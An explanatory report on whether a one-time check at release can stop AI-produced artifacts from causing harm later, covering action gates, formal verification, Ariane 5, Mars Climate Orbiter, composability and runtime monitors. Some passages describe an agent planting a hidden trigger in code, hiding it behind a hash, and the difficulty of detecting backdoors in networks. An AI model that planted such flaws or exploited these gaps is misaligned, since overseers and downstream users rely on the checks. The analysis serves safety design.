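# AI-produced artifacts that cause harm only after release, and what a check at release can catch

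## What does a gate on an AI agent's actions check, and what is an artifact?

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a large language model, that carries out tasks by using software tools, for example to send an email, move money or change a setting on a machine. Engineers can require a check to approve such actions before they happen. But much of an agent's work produces an artifact, which is something the agent hands over to somebody else, such as a program, a drawing of a machine part, an order for a strand of DNA, a report or a dataset. An artifact can be harmless when delivered and do damage a year later, somewhere its producer doesn't know about.

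### Guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a body of research on strict checks, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing a model can turn up examples of bad behaviour, but that finding none shows little. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, for example, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes a quantitative guarantee instead, built from three components.

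The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves, or bounds the probability, that an output meets the specification under the world model. For a tank that fills through an inlet valve, the world model holds the equations that relate valve position to inflow and inflow to water level. The specification might require that the level never pass 95 percent. The verifier then has to show that a particular command, such as holding the valve open for two minutes, keeps the water within that limit given its current level.

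Specifications can also be probabilistic. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example that compares two courses of events:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI controller running, and would not have if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

A specification needs a world model to refer to harm. Dalrymple and his co-authors point out that without one, a verifier can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, such as a sensor reading to a command. A world model lets the verifier relate inputs to outcomes, such as a dry floor.

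The world model need not be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, another co-author, gives the example of a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be true without specifying the actual temperature. The model must allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. This makes the check conservative. It rejects whatever it cannot show to be safe, so it also rejects some safe things. The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, which is fairly easy for a tank but much harder for anything released for use elsewhere.

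### Guarantees for high-stakes actions only

Nobody can yet prove much about the inside of a large language model. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, grants this in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and proposes leaving the model unverified. The model can run any computation, but it has to deliver a solution together with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A gatekeeper between the model and the world checks the proof and lets the solution through only if the proof holds. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of code.

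An *action gate* is a check that must approve an action before the agent can carry it out. Engineers can reduce the checking further by gating only some actions, because most of what an agent does, such as reading a file or looking up a balance, changes nothing. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a design for agents that must follow a written policy, sends only the tool calls that change something to a verifier. That verifier is an AI sub-agent, and its approval is not a proof. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends permission gates for irreversible actions. Engineers could leave the agent itself unverified and require a formal guarantee only for its high-stakes actions.

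Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop at which the 2024 paper took shape, objects in the same discussion that advocates argue for feasibility using examples from closed, well-understood domains, and for importance using examples from everything else. His objection applies when the agent's output is advice to a person, since whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about that person's life. Checking an action on a valve is much easier. *AI Agent Systems* raises a different worry, that steps which are each safe can add up to an unacceptable risk, so some designs check the whole plan. The system in *Soteria* (2026) verifies, before anything runs, that each tool call meets its preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck halfway, and that every possible run of it complies with policy.

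### A valve command, from request to execution

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of a mixing tank. An operator asks for more liquid, and the agent turns the request into the command "Open inlet valve for filling" for the programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs the machine. The gate intercepts the command, finds the rule that applies and reads the tank level. It should allow the command if the level is 50 percent and refuse it if the level is 96 percent.

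*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a working gate of this kind for an AI assistant on commercial air-drying equipment. Every setting change passes through one fixed piece of code, which checks whether the control point is on the permitted list, whether the value is in range, whether a person has intervened recently and whether a guard condition holds. If the checks pass, the code writes the value and reads it back. It logs every command, accepted or refused.

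When money is at stake, a gate may require a proof. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes a design in which compliance officers write a rule in English, such as that no trade may exceed 10 percent of the firm's available daily capital. An AI system translates the rule in advance into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. When the agent proposes a trade, an intermediary intercepts the call, adds the current state of the firm's capital, and restates the trade as a conjecture that it satisfies the rules. The trade goes ahead only if Lean's proof checker confirms the conjecture. Rashie calls this certainty, which is too strong, because the proof covers only the translated rule, which may not match the English one. Rashie names the translation step as the system's main vulnerability.

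An approval can also become outdated before the agent acts, because a policy may change, a reading may expire, or the agent may alter the amount or the recipient. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a company preprint, place the gate at the "execution boundary", the last point at which someone can still refuse an action before it has an external effect. They propose tying each approval to one exact action and issuing a permission that works once, but note that this does not establish a correct outcome. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI operators for chemical plants, shows that a command can name a real controller, stay within its range and still make the process worse.

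The valve example generalizes. Let σ(c, s) be the correct verdict on command c when the machine is in state s, and suppose σ(c, s₁) is "allow" and σ(c, s₂) is "deny". A checker that reads only the command returns the same answer in both states, so it is wrong in one of them. Guessing does not help, because a checker that allows with probability q is right with probability q in the first state and 1 − q in the second, for an average of q + (1 − q) = 1 correct answer out of two.

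Taukoor and colleagues also tested this with four language models and 15 pairs of cases. Given the command and the rules but no machine state, none of the models reliably told the cases in a pair apart. Given the state as well, the best model got 13 pairs right and the worst got none. These scores are weak evidence about models in general, because the test is small, the researchers wrote most of it themselves, and they ran no command on real or simulated equipment. The argument about the missing state does not depend on these scores.

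A gate on a valve can overcome the problem because the missing information is available. The gate reads the level of the tank that is about to fill, the effect follows within seconds, and the same people run the gate and the tank.

### A pump-control library, from request to use

Suppose a pump manufacturer asks an agent to write a small software library for filling tanks, meaning code that other programs can call. Its main function, `fill_to`, opens the inlet valve, starts the pump, monitors the level sensor and stops when the reading reaches a target. The agent writes the code and tests it on a simulated tank, where it works. Then the agent calls a tool that uploads the library to a public registry, where anyone can install it.

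An upload of this kind plausibly warrants a gate, and Wu and colleagues count software deployment among the actions with serious consequences, along with financial transfers and commands to physical devices. So the gate intercepts the call. It can confirm that the firm authorised the upload, that the account and registry are correct, and that the file is the one the firm approved. All of these checks pass, so the gate allows the library to be released.

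Four months later an engineer at a dairy installs it to fill a tank with caustic cleaning fluid. The simulated sensor reported the level every second, but the dairy's sensor reports it only every thirty seconds, so `fill_to` keeps pumping on an old reading and the tank overflows. No AI agent acted at the dairy, so no action gate ran there. The only gate in this example checked a file transfer, and its decision on that transfer was correct.

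A stricter gate would inspect the file's contents. Dalrymple et al. include programs among the things to verify, and one of their examples is translating code from one programming language into another. The specification requires that the new program behave like the old one and lack certain classes of security hole. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. For `fill_to`, a similar verifier might prove that the pump always stops within a second of reaching the target, provided that a fresh reading arrives every second. The proof would be valid, but the tank would still overflow because that condition fails at the dairy, which nobody at the pump firm knows exists.

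The argument about valve commands applies almost unchanged here, with the library in place of the command and the plant in place of the machine state. The same file is safe in a plant with a fast sensor and unsafe at the dairy, so a check that reads only the file and answers yes or no must be wrong about one of them. If it refuses the library, the plant with the fast sensor can't use it. Every kind of artifact raises the question of whether a check made once, at release, can cover effects that depend on later use.

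### The terms, and five kinds of artifact

*Release* is the moment an artifact leaves its producer's control and others can use it. A *release gate* is an action gate applied once, to the act of handing the artifact over. It may be as shallow as the check on the upload or as deep as a proof about the code. A *downstream user* is any person, organisation or machine that deploys the artifact, combines it with other things or relies on it after release. The *context of use* is the setting in which that happens, including the inputs, the other components present and the user's aims. Software is only one case:

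| Kind | Artifact | Release | Downstream user | Context of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | the pump-control library | upload to the registry | the dairy's engineer | the dairy's sensors, valves and other code |
| Engineering design | a drawing of a pipe bracket | e-mail to a machine shop | the builder who fits the bracket | the load, the heat and the bolts around it |
| Synthesis order | an order for a DNA sequence | submission to a synthesis company | the laboratory that receives the DNA | the organism that gets the sequence, and the laboratory's purpose |
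| Document | a maintenance manual | publication on a website | the technician who follows it | the model and age of the machine at hand |
| Dataset | labelled photographs of corroded pipes | posting to a public archive | a team that trains an inspection program on them | the pipes that the program later inspects |

Artifacts have also moved to the centre of the best-known research programme in this field, Safeguarded AI, run by the British funding agency ARIA. In his 2024 thesis for the programme, Dalrymple aimed to demonstrate a "gatekeeper" that keeps an autonomous agent within agreed limits, and to win international consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind one. In the May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, now the programme's director, judged timely consensus less likely. By then she had moved £18m from training specialised models to verification tools, with the aim that AI-produced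 artifacts such as code and chip designs should carry quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple had explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the needed skills anyway.

Ammann recognizes that people who did not produce such guarantees must be able to rely on them. Like the dairy engineer, they need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in front of them. Proof-carrying code, an older idea for the same situation, is a program that comes with a proof for the recipient to check before running it.

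Harm after release can start with an honest flaw, where the agent by mistake writes code that doesn't allow for slow sensors, so the tank can overflow. It can start with a planted flaw, where an intruder or the agent itself adds a line that makes `fill_to` ignore the sensor after a certain date. It can also start with misuse of a sound artifact, where the library works correctly but a saboteur calls it with a target above the rim of the tank.

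## When does harm belong to the artifact, and when to the way it is used?

The dairy's tank overflowed because of the pump-control library and the slow sensor together. To separate the artifact from its surroundings, let H(a, c) be true when artifact a causes harm in context of use c. For this library, H is true at the dairy and false in a plant with a fast sensor.

Let C be the set of all contexts that may arise after release. A release gate is *sound* if it never approves an artifact that can later cause harm:

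if the gate approves a, then H(a, c) is false for every c in C

The condition has to cover all of C because the gate runs only once, and people can then take the artifact wherever they choose. So whether a sound gate can approve an artifact depends on both what the artifact does and how far C extends.

### Harm everywhere, harm in some places, and open contexts

Some artifacts cause harm in every context. For example, if a library erases the disk of any computer that loads it, H(a, c) is true for every c. The gate can catch this harm without knowing the context, because an inspector can load the library on a spare computer and see what would happen on any other.

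Other artifacts do harm only in certain contexts, and somebody can enforce a limit that keeps those contexts out of C. The pump firm could add a few lines to `fill_to` that measure the age of the last sensor reading and close the valve when it is more than a second old. At the dairy, the function would then stop almost at once. The engineer would have to find out why the tank was nearly empty, but it would not flood. The gate can check these lines because they are in the file. A warning in the manual to "use only with fast sensors" is much less effective, because an engineer can install the library without reading it, so the dairy stays in C. An enforced limit also needs a harmless way to stop. Closing an inlet valve is usually harmless, but stopping a cooling pump may not be.

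General-purpose tools are the hardest artifacts to check at release, because nobody can list the contexts they will be used in or exclude the harmful ones. A compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run, translates ransomware as readily as payroll software. Somebody will eventually compile ransomware, so C contains a context in which H is true, and a sound gate must reject the compiler. Better inspection doesn't help, since the compiler has no defect to find. A sound gate must reject text editors and spreadsheets for the same reason. A gate can stay sound by approving nothing, but anyone who wants useful tools released has to accept a gate that is unsound for some contexts.

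Arguably, the harm from ransomware belongs to its author, and H should not count it against the compiler. If H counts only harm that results when an artifact departs from its specification, a compiler that translates correctly passes. So does the pump library, if its specification covers only fresh readings, and so does a flawless design for a bomb fuse. Alternatively, H could count only harm that would not have happened without the release, which resembles the comparison Dalrymple uses for AI controllers. An ordinary new compiler passes this test too, because the ransomware author already has several others. But the result then depends on what else is available, which an inspector can't learn from the file either.

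### Latent defects and triggers

Harm can arise after release from a latent defect, a trigger, a change of context, or a combination of individually harmless parts.

A *latent defect* is a flaw present at release that has an effect only under later conditions. Suppose a maintenance program counts pump cycles in a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. At 40 cycles a day, the counter reaches that limit after about 819 days. It might then jump to a negative number, and an alarm set for 50,000 cycles would never sound. A week of testing wouldn't reach the limit, but an inspector who thinks of the problem can start the counter at 32,760 and see the failure in minutes.

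A *trigger* also makes H true only in some contexts, but somebody chose the condition, such as a date or a particular input, often to escape the tests. Suppose a planted line makes `fill_to` ignore the sensor when the target, a 32-bit number, equals one secret value. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it. Reading the code may be more promising, but theory limits what any checker can decide about a program's behaviour. In *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a technical report on tools for modelling secure systems, Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) grant that inspection may not settle whether a program is a Trojan horse, a malicious program that passes for a useful one. They explain that people therefore try to build systems that stay secure even with malicious programs running inside them.

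With both of these routes, everything that matters about the flaw is in the file, even if it is hard to find, but harm from a change of context depends on a fact that the artifact doesn't contain.

### Change of context: Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

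One part of that software aligns the unit before launch and serves no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without realigning the unit, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

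The alignment code computes a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converts it to a 16-bit signed integer. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the value could not exceed the 16-bit limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded that limit, the conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The failed unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

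The same software *a* was harmless on Ariane 4 and harmful on Ariane 5, so in the model's notation H(a, Ariane 4) was false and H(a, Ariane 5) was true. Approving the software after a release check against Ariane 4 flights would have been correct.

Engineers had examined the conversions in the code, found seven variables that might cause an error, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The source code did not refer to any justification for this decision. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody had to check the unit against that trajectory.

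The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software. It also found that the same software could not fail in this way on Ariane 4. Both findings can be true because a design can be adequate for one rocket and wrong for another. For a release check, it matters more that the decisive fact was in the trajectory data, which the Ariane 5 project had but someone inspecting only the software would not have had.

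The board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals for the new trajectory would have exposed the problem. Engineers simulated the complete flight many times, but with a software stand-in for the reference unit, partly because they considered the real unit already qualified. After the accident, simulations with the unit's real software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

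Two of the board's proposals bear on what a producer can do at release. The board said that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of the limits on its use, and that reviewers should search flight software for unwritten assumptions. It also preferred to treat software as faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct, as a conservative check would. This differed from the prevailing view that software counts as correct until somebody shows a fault.

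### Combination: Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, when the spacecraft passed too close to Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a file passed between two pieces of ground software.

The orbiter steadied itself with spinning flywheels. It occasionally fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that had built up in them, and each firing also nudged the spacecraft off its path. A program called SM_FORCES computed the push from each firing and wrote it to a file in pound-seconds. The navigation software used the file to estimate the trajectory, but it read the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

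The error in each thruster firing was small, but the errors accumulated over nine months, and firings came 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected because sunlight pressed unevenly on the orbiter's lopsided solar array. After the last course correction, engineers expected a first pass 226 km above Mars. Over the following week they lowered their estimate to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival to as low as 110 km. A reconstruction with the corrected numbers gave 57 km, below the 80 km minimum the orbiter could survive.

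The orbiter is only weak evidence that sound parts can make an unsound whole, because one of the parts was faulty by the project's own standard. Neither program could cause harm by itself, and a file in pound-seconds is fine for a program that uses pound-seconds. But the written interface specification required newton-seconds, and SM_FORCES did not follow it. Checking that program alone against the specification would have found the error. NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

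### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Without an interface specification, no check on a single program could have determined whether it was safe. Suppose two programs write thruster data, one in pounds and one in newtons, and two others read it, again one in each unit. A writer and a reader work together safely if they use the same unit. Now suppose an inspector wants to certify programs one at a time, so that a system is safe exactly when all of its programs are certified. Each program belongs to a safe system, so the inspector must certify all four. But then the pound writer and the newton reader are both certified, and using them together would lose the orbiter, so no such certificate can exist. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a proof of the same form about AI agents.

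Computer security researchers encountered a subtler version of the problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to build large confidential systems out of verified parts. In their simplest setting, information is either high (secret) or low (visible to anyone). A component is secure if someone who watches its low outputs learns nothing about its high inputs, but a system built by connecting secure components may not be secure.

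The plainest example comes from Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, a textbook. A device takes two secret bits, H₁ and H₂, and combines them with a random bit R by exclusive or (written ⊕), which gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The device publishes the result L and sends R out through a secret channel, for whoever needs to decode the message:

L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R

Since R is random, L looks random too and reveals nothing. If someone then connects the secret channel carrying R to the H₂ input, the device computes H₁ ⊕ R ⊕ R. The two copies of R cancel, so L equals H₁, and the device outputs the secret bit publicly while working exactly as designed.

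Daryl McCullough, who published *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), found an example with two components, which he and his co-authors repeated in the Romulus report. Component A receives any number of secret inputs and produces secret outputs at random times. Then it sends the public signal "stop" and announces whether the total number of secret inputs and outputs before the signal was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A may have added a random output that flips the answer. Component B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

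Now connect them, so that each one's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, and A's "stop" goes to B. Let m be the number of secret messages that pass between the two, x the number of secret inputs that reach A from outside, and y the number that reach B from outside. Both components count all m messages:

A announces whether m + x is odd or even

B announces whether m + y is odd or even

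The sum of the two counts is 2m + x + y. Since 2m is always even, the random messages that hid the secret inputs don't affect whether the sum is odd or even. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", then x + y is odd, and anyone who sees both announcements knows that at least one secret input came from outside. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues point out that people can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

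McCullough's stricter test for components, *restrictiveness*, fixes this. It requires, among other things, that a secret input just before a public one make no difference to later public behaviour. Component B fails because a secret input just before "stop" changes what B announces, and once "stop" has arrived B can no longer add a random message to hide the change. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), McCullough described restrictiveness as a property that the whole system has if every component has it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved his conjecture that a weaker security property also carries over to the whole, as long as the connections contain no feedback. Anderson agrees that feedback causes most of the low-level problems, but adds that real systems contain a lot of it.

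These results concern secrecy, but combining artifacts can cause other kinds of harm by a simpler mechanism. If a forbidden result requires two capabilities and two AI agents have one each, the agents are safe separately but not together. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this for a formal model of AI capabilities, while acknowledging that the idea is old. He works for a vendor and has a provisional patent on the checking method. He also reports that 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from public benchmarks contained steps that needed several capabilities at once. This shows that such dependencies are common in ordinary tasks, but it is little evidence of how often they lead to harm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, gives the example of drug synthesis, where each step may be innocuous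 but the sequence illegal. A buyer can likewise divide an order for dangerous DNA among several suppliers.

Given a complete list of the rules by which capabilities combine, Spera's method quickly computes everything a set of components can reach. Whoever checks an artifact at release has neither the list nor the set, because the other components belong to people the producer doesn't know.

Without such a list, the obvious approach is to test combinations. Software engineers have methods for this, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), a paper on AI agents whose surrounding software changes over time, describes tests for faults that appear only when particular settings meet. The number of combinations grows quickly:

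| Components | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

The 40 components form 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2) and 9,880 groups of three (40 × 39 × 38 / 6). Testing all the pairs is feasible, but it would miss any harm that needs three components at once. There are 2⁴⁰ possible groups of any size, or about a trillion. These counts also assume that the 40 components are known, but the library's producer doesn't know which ones the dairy uses.

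### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can avoid most of this counting if each component comes with an *assume-guarantee contract*. The contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A describes how the component's surroundings behave, and the guarantee G describes what the component does as long as A holds. The proof about `fill_to` that held only for fresh readings already has this form:

A: a fresh sensor reading arrives every second

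G: the pump stops within a second of the level reaching the target

The dairy's sensor would have its own contract, guaranteeing a fresh reading every thirty seconds. An engineer who compared the two contracts would see, before any cleaning fluid flowed, that this guarantee does not satisfy the library's assumption. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) explains that engineers can analyse a whole system using only the contracts, and that their results will hold for any components that meet them.

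Suppose each of 40 components connects to three others, which makes 60 connections. With contracts, engineers check each component against its own contract and compare the contracts at each connection, for 100 checks instead of 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Contracts also resolve the puzzle of the four thruster programs, because a contract can fix newton-seconds as the unit for everyone. Like any conservative check, this one rejects some harmless things. The program that writes pounds and the program that reads pounds both fail, although they would have worked together.

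Contracts help a release gate less, because a component can meet its contract and still cause harm. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines a component as satisfying its contract if the assumption (A) fails or the guarantee (G) holds. At the dairy the assumption fails, so the library satisfies its contract while the tank overflows. The gate can establish "if A, then G" from the file, but only somebody at the dairy can establish A, unless the producer builds a check of A into the library, such as the lines that close the valve on an old reading.

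Contracts also cover only what somebody thought to write down. Ariane 5's software depended on a limit to horizontal velocity that appeared in no specification of the unit. Components can also affect each other through channels that no contract mentions. In one of Anderson's examples, a system produces data so fast that it overwhelms the receiver. A saboteur who sets `fill_to` above the rim of the tank can make it overflow without violating A or G, since the sensor still reports every second and the pump would stop on time if the fluid reached the target.

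The secrecy results show a deeper gap in contracts of this kind, which describe single runs of a system. An engineer can tell from one run whether the pump stopped in time, but not whether a system leaks, because that depends on what else the system could have done. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes a system that can produce every combination of secret inputs and public outputs. It leaks nothing, since any output is compatible with any secret. If the system is then restricted to runs in which each public output repeats the previous secret input, it publishes all its secrets, even though every remaining run was possible before. McLean concludes that the best-known theorem for combining specifications of this kind, by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, does not directly apply to such secrecy properties. Engineers who need secrecy must require a stronger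 property of each component, such as restrictiveness.

### How much a perfect inspector could stop

How much all this limits a release gate depends on how many harmful artifacts are harmful everywhere and how many only in some contexts. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose AI agents produce 20 artifacts that would each cause harm if released. Of these, 12 are harmful in themselves, whatever the context, and 8 are harmful only in some contexts. The gate inspects each artifact without knowing where it will go. It finds 90 percent of the 12 and none of the 8:

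0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and 10.8 / 20 = 54 percent

A perfect inspector would find all 12 and still none of the 8:

12 / 20 = 60 percent

So a perfect inspection would add 6 percentage points and still miss 40 percent of the harmful artifacts. Enforced limits do more in this example. If producers can build a limit into 4 of the 8, such as the check on the age of a sensor reading, the 90-percent gate and the limits together deal with 14.8 of the 20, or 74 percent.

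The gate could also refuse all 8. If each had 50 users and harmed only one of them, this would prevent 8 harmful uses and block 392 harmless ones.

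## Can a checker tell from a program what it will do later?

The perfect inspector in the last example found every artifact that was harmful in itself. Nobody can build that inspector for software, because a theorem from the 1950s shows that no checker can correctly report what every program will do. Engineers still prove useful facts about particular programs by writing them in a way that makes a proof possible.

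### Rice's theorem

The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953. He showed that if some programs have a certain behavior, such as overfilling a tank, and others don't, no checker can accept every possible program, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the program has that behavior.

One awkward program is enough to prove this. Suppose somebody claims to have such a checker, `check`, which answers "unsafe" if a program ever overfills the tank and "safe" if it never does. Write a program called `contrary` that contains a copy of `check` and runs it on `contrary`'s own text. (Another standard theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text.) Then `contrary` acts on the answer:

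if the answer is "safe", open the inlet valve and leave it open

if the answer is "unsafe", exit without touching the valve

Either way the answer was wrong, so `check` is not always correct. The same construction works for other properties. Given one program that has the property and one that lacks it, `contrary` imitates whichever one makes the answer wrong.

The theorem concerns what programs do. A checker can easily answer questions about their text, such as whether a file contains the word `open_valve`. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state the machine can be in, but a program with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

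Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue from this finiteness in *Provably safe systems* that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, some sequence of events must break it, and a capable enough attacker may find that sequence. This is correct, but it helps little in practice because a proof that exists may be far too long for anyone to find.

Someone hiding a trigger can make the inspector's job harder still. The planted line in `fill_to` might compare a stored value with a cryptographic hash of the target, a scrambled number that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An inspector would see that a condition exists but might not be able to work out what input meets it. In a trained neural network, even the existence of the condition can be cryptographically hard to detect, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. Shafi Goldwasser and her co-authors proved this for certain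 kinds of model in 2022.

### Programs written to be checked

Rice's theorem applies only to checkers that must give the right answer about every program. A conservative check avoids this limit by accepting only programs that come with a proof of safety. It finds no proof for `contrary` and rejects it, and `contrary` then exits without touching the valve. The check has rejected a harmless program, which is a drawback but not a breach of safety.

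Critics of formal verification often cite the halting problem, which concerns whether a program ever stops and is closely related to Rice's theorem. Omohundro replies that engineers don't need to verify every possible program, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable.

A tank controller shows what designing for verification involves. Suppose the level must never pass 95 cm and the pump can raise it by at most 0.5 cm in a second. Once a second the program reads the level *h*, and it keeps the valve open only if *h* is at most 94.5. The proof takes a few lines:

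- The level starts at or below 95.
- If *h* ≤ 94.5, the level one second later is at most 94.5 + 0.5 = 95.
- If *h* > 94.5, the program closes the valve and the level does not rise.

So if the level is within the limit at one reading, it stays within the limit until the next, and therefore always. Mathematicians use the word "invariant" for a statement that every step preserves, such as "the level is at most 95". The proof covers runs of any length, which testing can't do. It works because the program is simple and its author chose a rule that keeps the invariant true. It also depends on assumptions, including a fresh reading every second, which the dairy's sensor did not provide.

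Most neural networks are much too complex for this kind of reasoning, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect that software with proofs will generally not consist of neural networks. They propose that AI systems discover useful methods and then write them as ordinary code with a proof. They divide the work into finding the method, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. For now, they consider writing the code and the proof the hard parts. Experts have verified whole systems by hand, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort.

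The effort goes into searching for a proof. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so splitting a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that there are 2ⁿ candidates of length *n*. Finding a proof of length 40 then means searching among 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. If a programmer can split the proof into two independent halves, the search covers 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that good programmers already work this way, since they build large programs from small functions and have a reason in mind why each one is correct.

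### What a monitor can stop

A monitor runs alongside a program, observes each step the program is about to take, and halts the program before a forbidden one, so it doesn't have to predict anything. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules such monitors can enforce. It defines them as having information only about the program's steps so far, not about its future steps or what it might have done instead.

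It follows that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule judges each run by itself, and only if a run that breaks the rule does so at a definite point, after which nothing can put it right. Rules of this kind are called safety properties, a term from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that is narrower than "safety" in everyday use. In symbols close to Lamport's:

run *r* breaks the rule exactly when, for some *i*, every run that starts with the first *i* steps of *r* breaks the rule

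"Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property because the first message sent after reading a file permanently violates it. "Every customer who pays is eventually served" is not a safety property, because a customer who is still waiting could always be served later. A monitor can stop a seller's program from doing anything else after taking payment, but it can't make the program deliver. Secrecy isn't a safety property either because, as McLean explained, whether a run leaks depends on what else the system could have done.

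A monitor that works by halting the program can't even enforce every safety property. Suppose the rule is that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a shared printer. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

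Suppose the pump-control library has two rules. The first is that the pressure in the pipe must never exceed 6 bar. A reading above 6 violates the rule, so this is a safety property, but the monitor has to act early because the pump takes time to stop. If the pump raises the pressure by at most 0.2 bar a second and needs two seconds to stop, and the monitor reads the pressure every second, it should stop the pump at the first reading above 5.4 bar. The previous reading was at most 5.4, so the pressure is now at most 5.6, and two more seconds bring it to at most 6.0. The rule is enforceable as long as only the pump can raise the pressure. If hot fluid expands in a closed pipe after the pump has stopped, the monitor cannot stop the pressure from rising.

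The second rule is that the library must never help to damage another firm's system. Suppose `fill_to` sends each reading to a supplier's server, and the server has a bug that makes it crash when a number has more than eight digits. The library takes exactly the same steps whether or not the server has the bug. So no point in the library's run marks the violation, and a monitor that reads only this run can't find one. (A proof about the library has the same trouble, since it would need a description of a server that the pump firm has never seen.)

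A monitor could instead enforce a stricter rule, for example that the library never sends anything over a network. Schneider observes that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but may halt acceptable runs. Here the supplier would lose all its readings to avoid one crash. The strictest rule permits no runs and so trivially enforces every safety property, just as a release gate that approves nothing is trivially sound.

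Unlike the secure components that leaked when someone connected them, two monitors watching the same program still enforce both their rules. Engineers can therefore split a long policy into short ones and enforce each separately. They can also build the monitor into the program. Schneider and his student Úlfar Erlingsson made prototypes that inserted the checks into existing machine code, for Intel processors and for Java, so that the program halted itself before breaking a rule. The pump firm's few lines that close the valve on an old reading are a small hand-written monitor, and a release gate could require them.

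The hard part is then defining the forbidden step. A program may have several ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and Schneider warns that the rule holds only if the monitor's definition of "send" includes them all. Later research extended his results, showing that monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as well as halt the program, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For a pump, a monitor that can open a relief valve is more useful than one that can only stop the program, though it can still act only on what it observes.

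### When the checked program is not the program that runs

People read source code, but computers run the machine code that a compiler makes from it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how much the two can differ.

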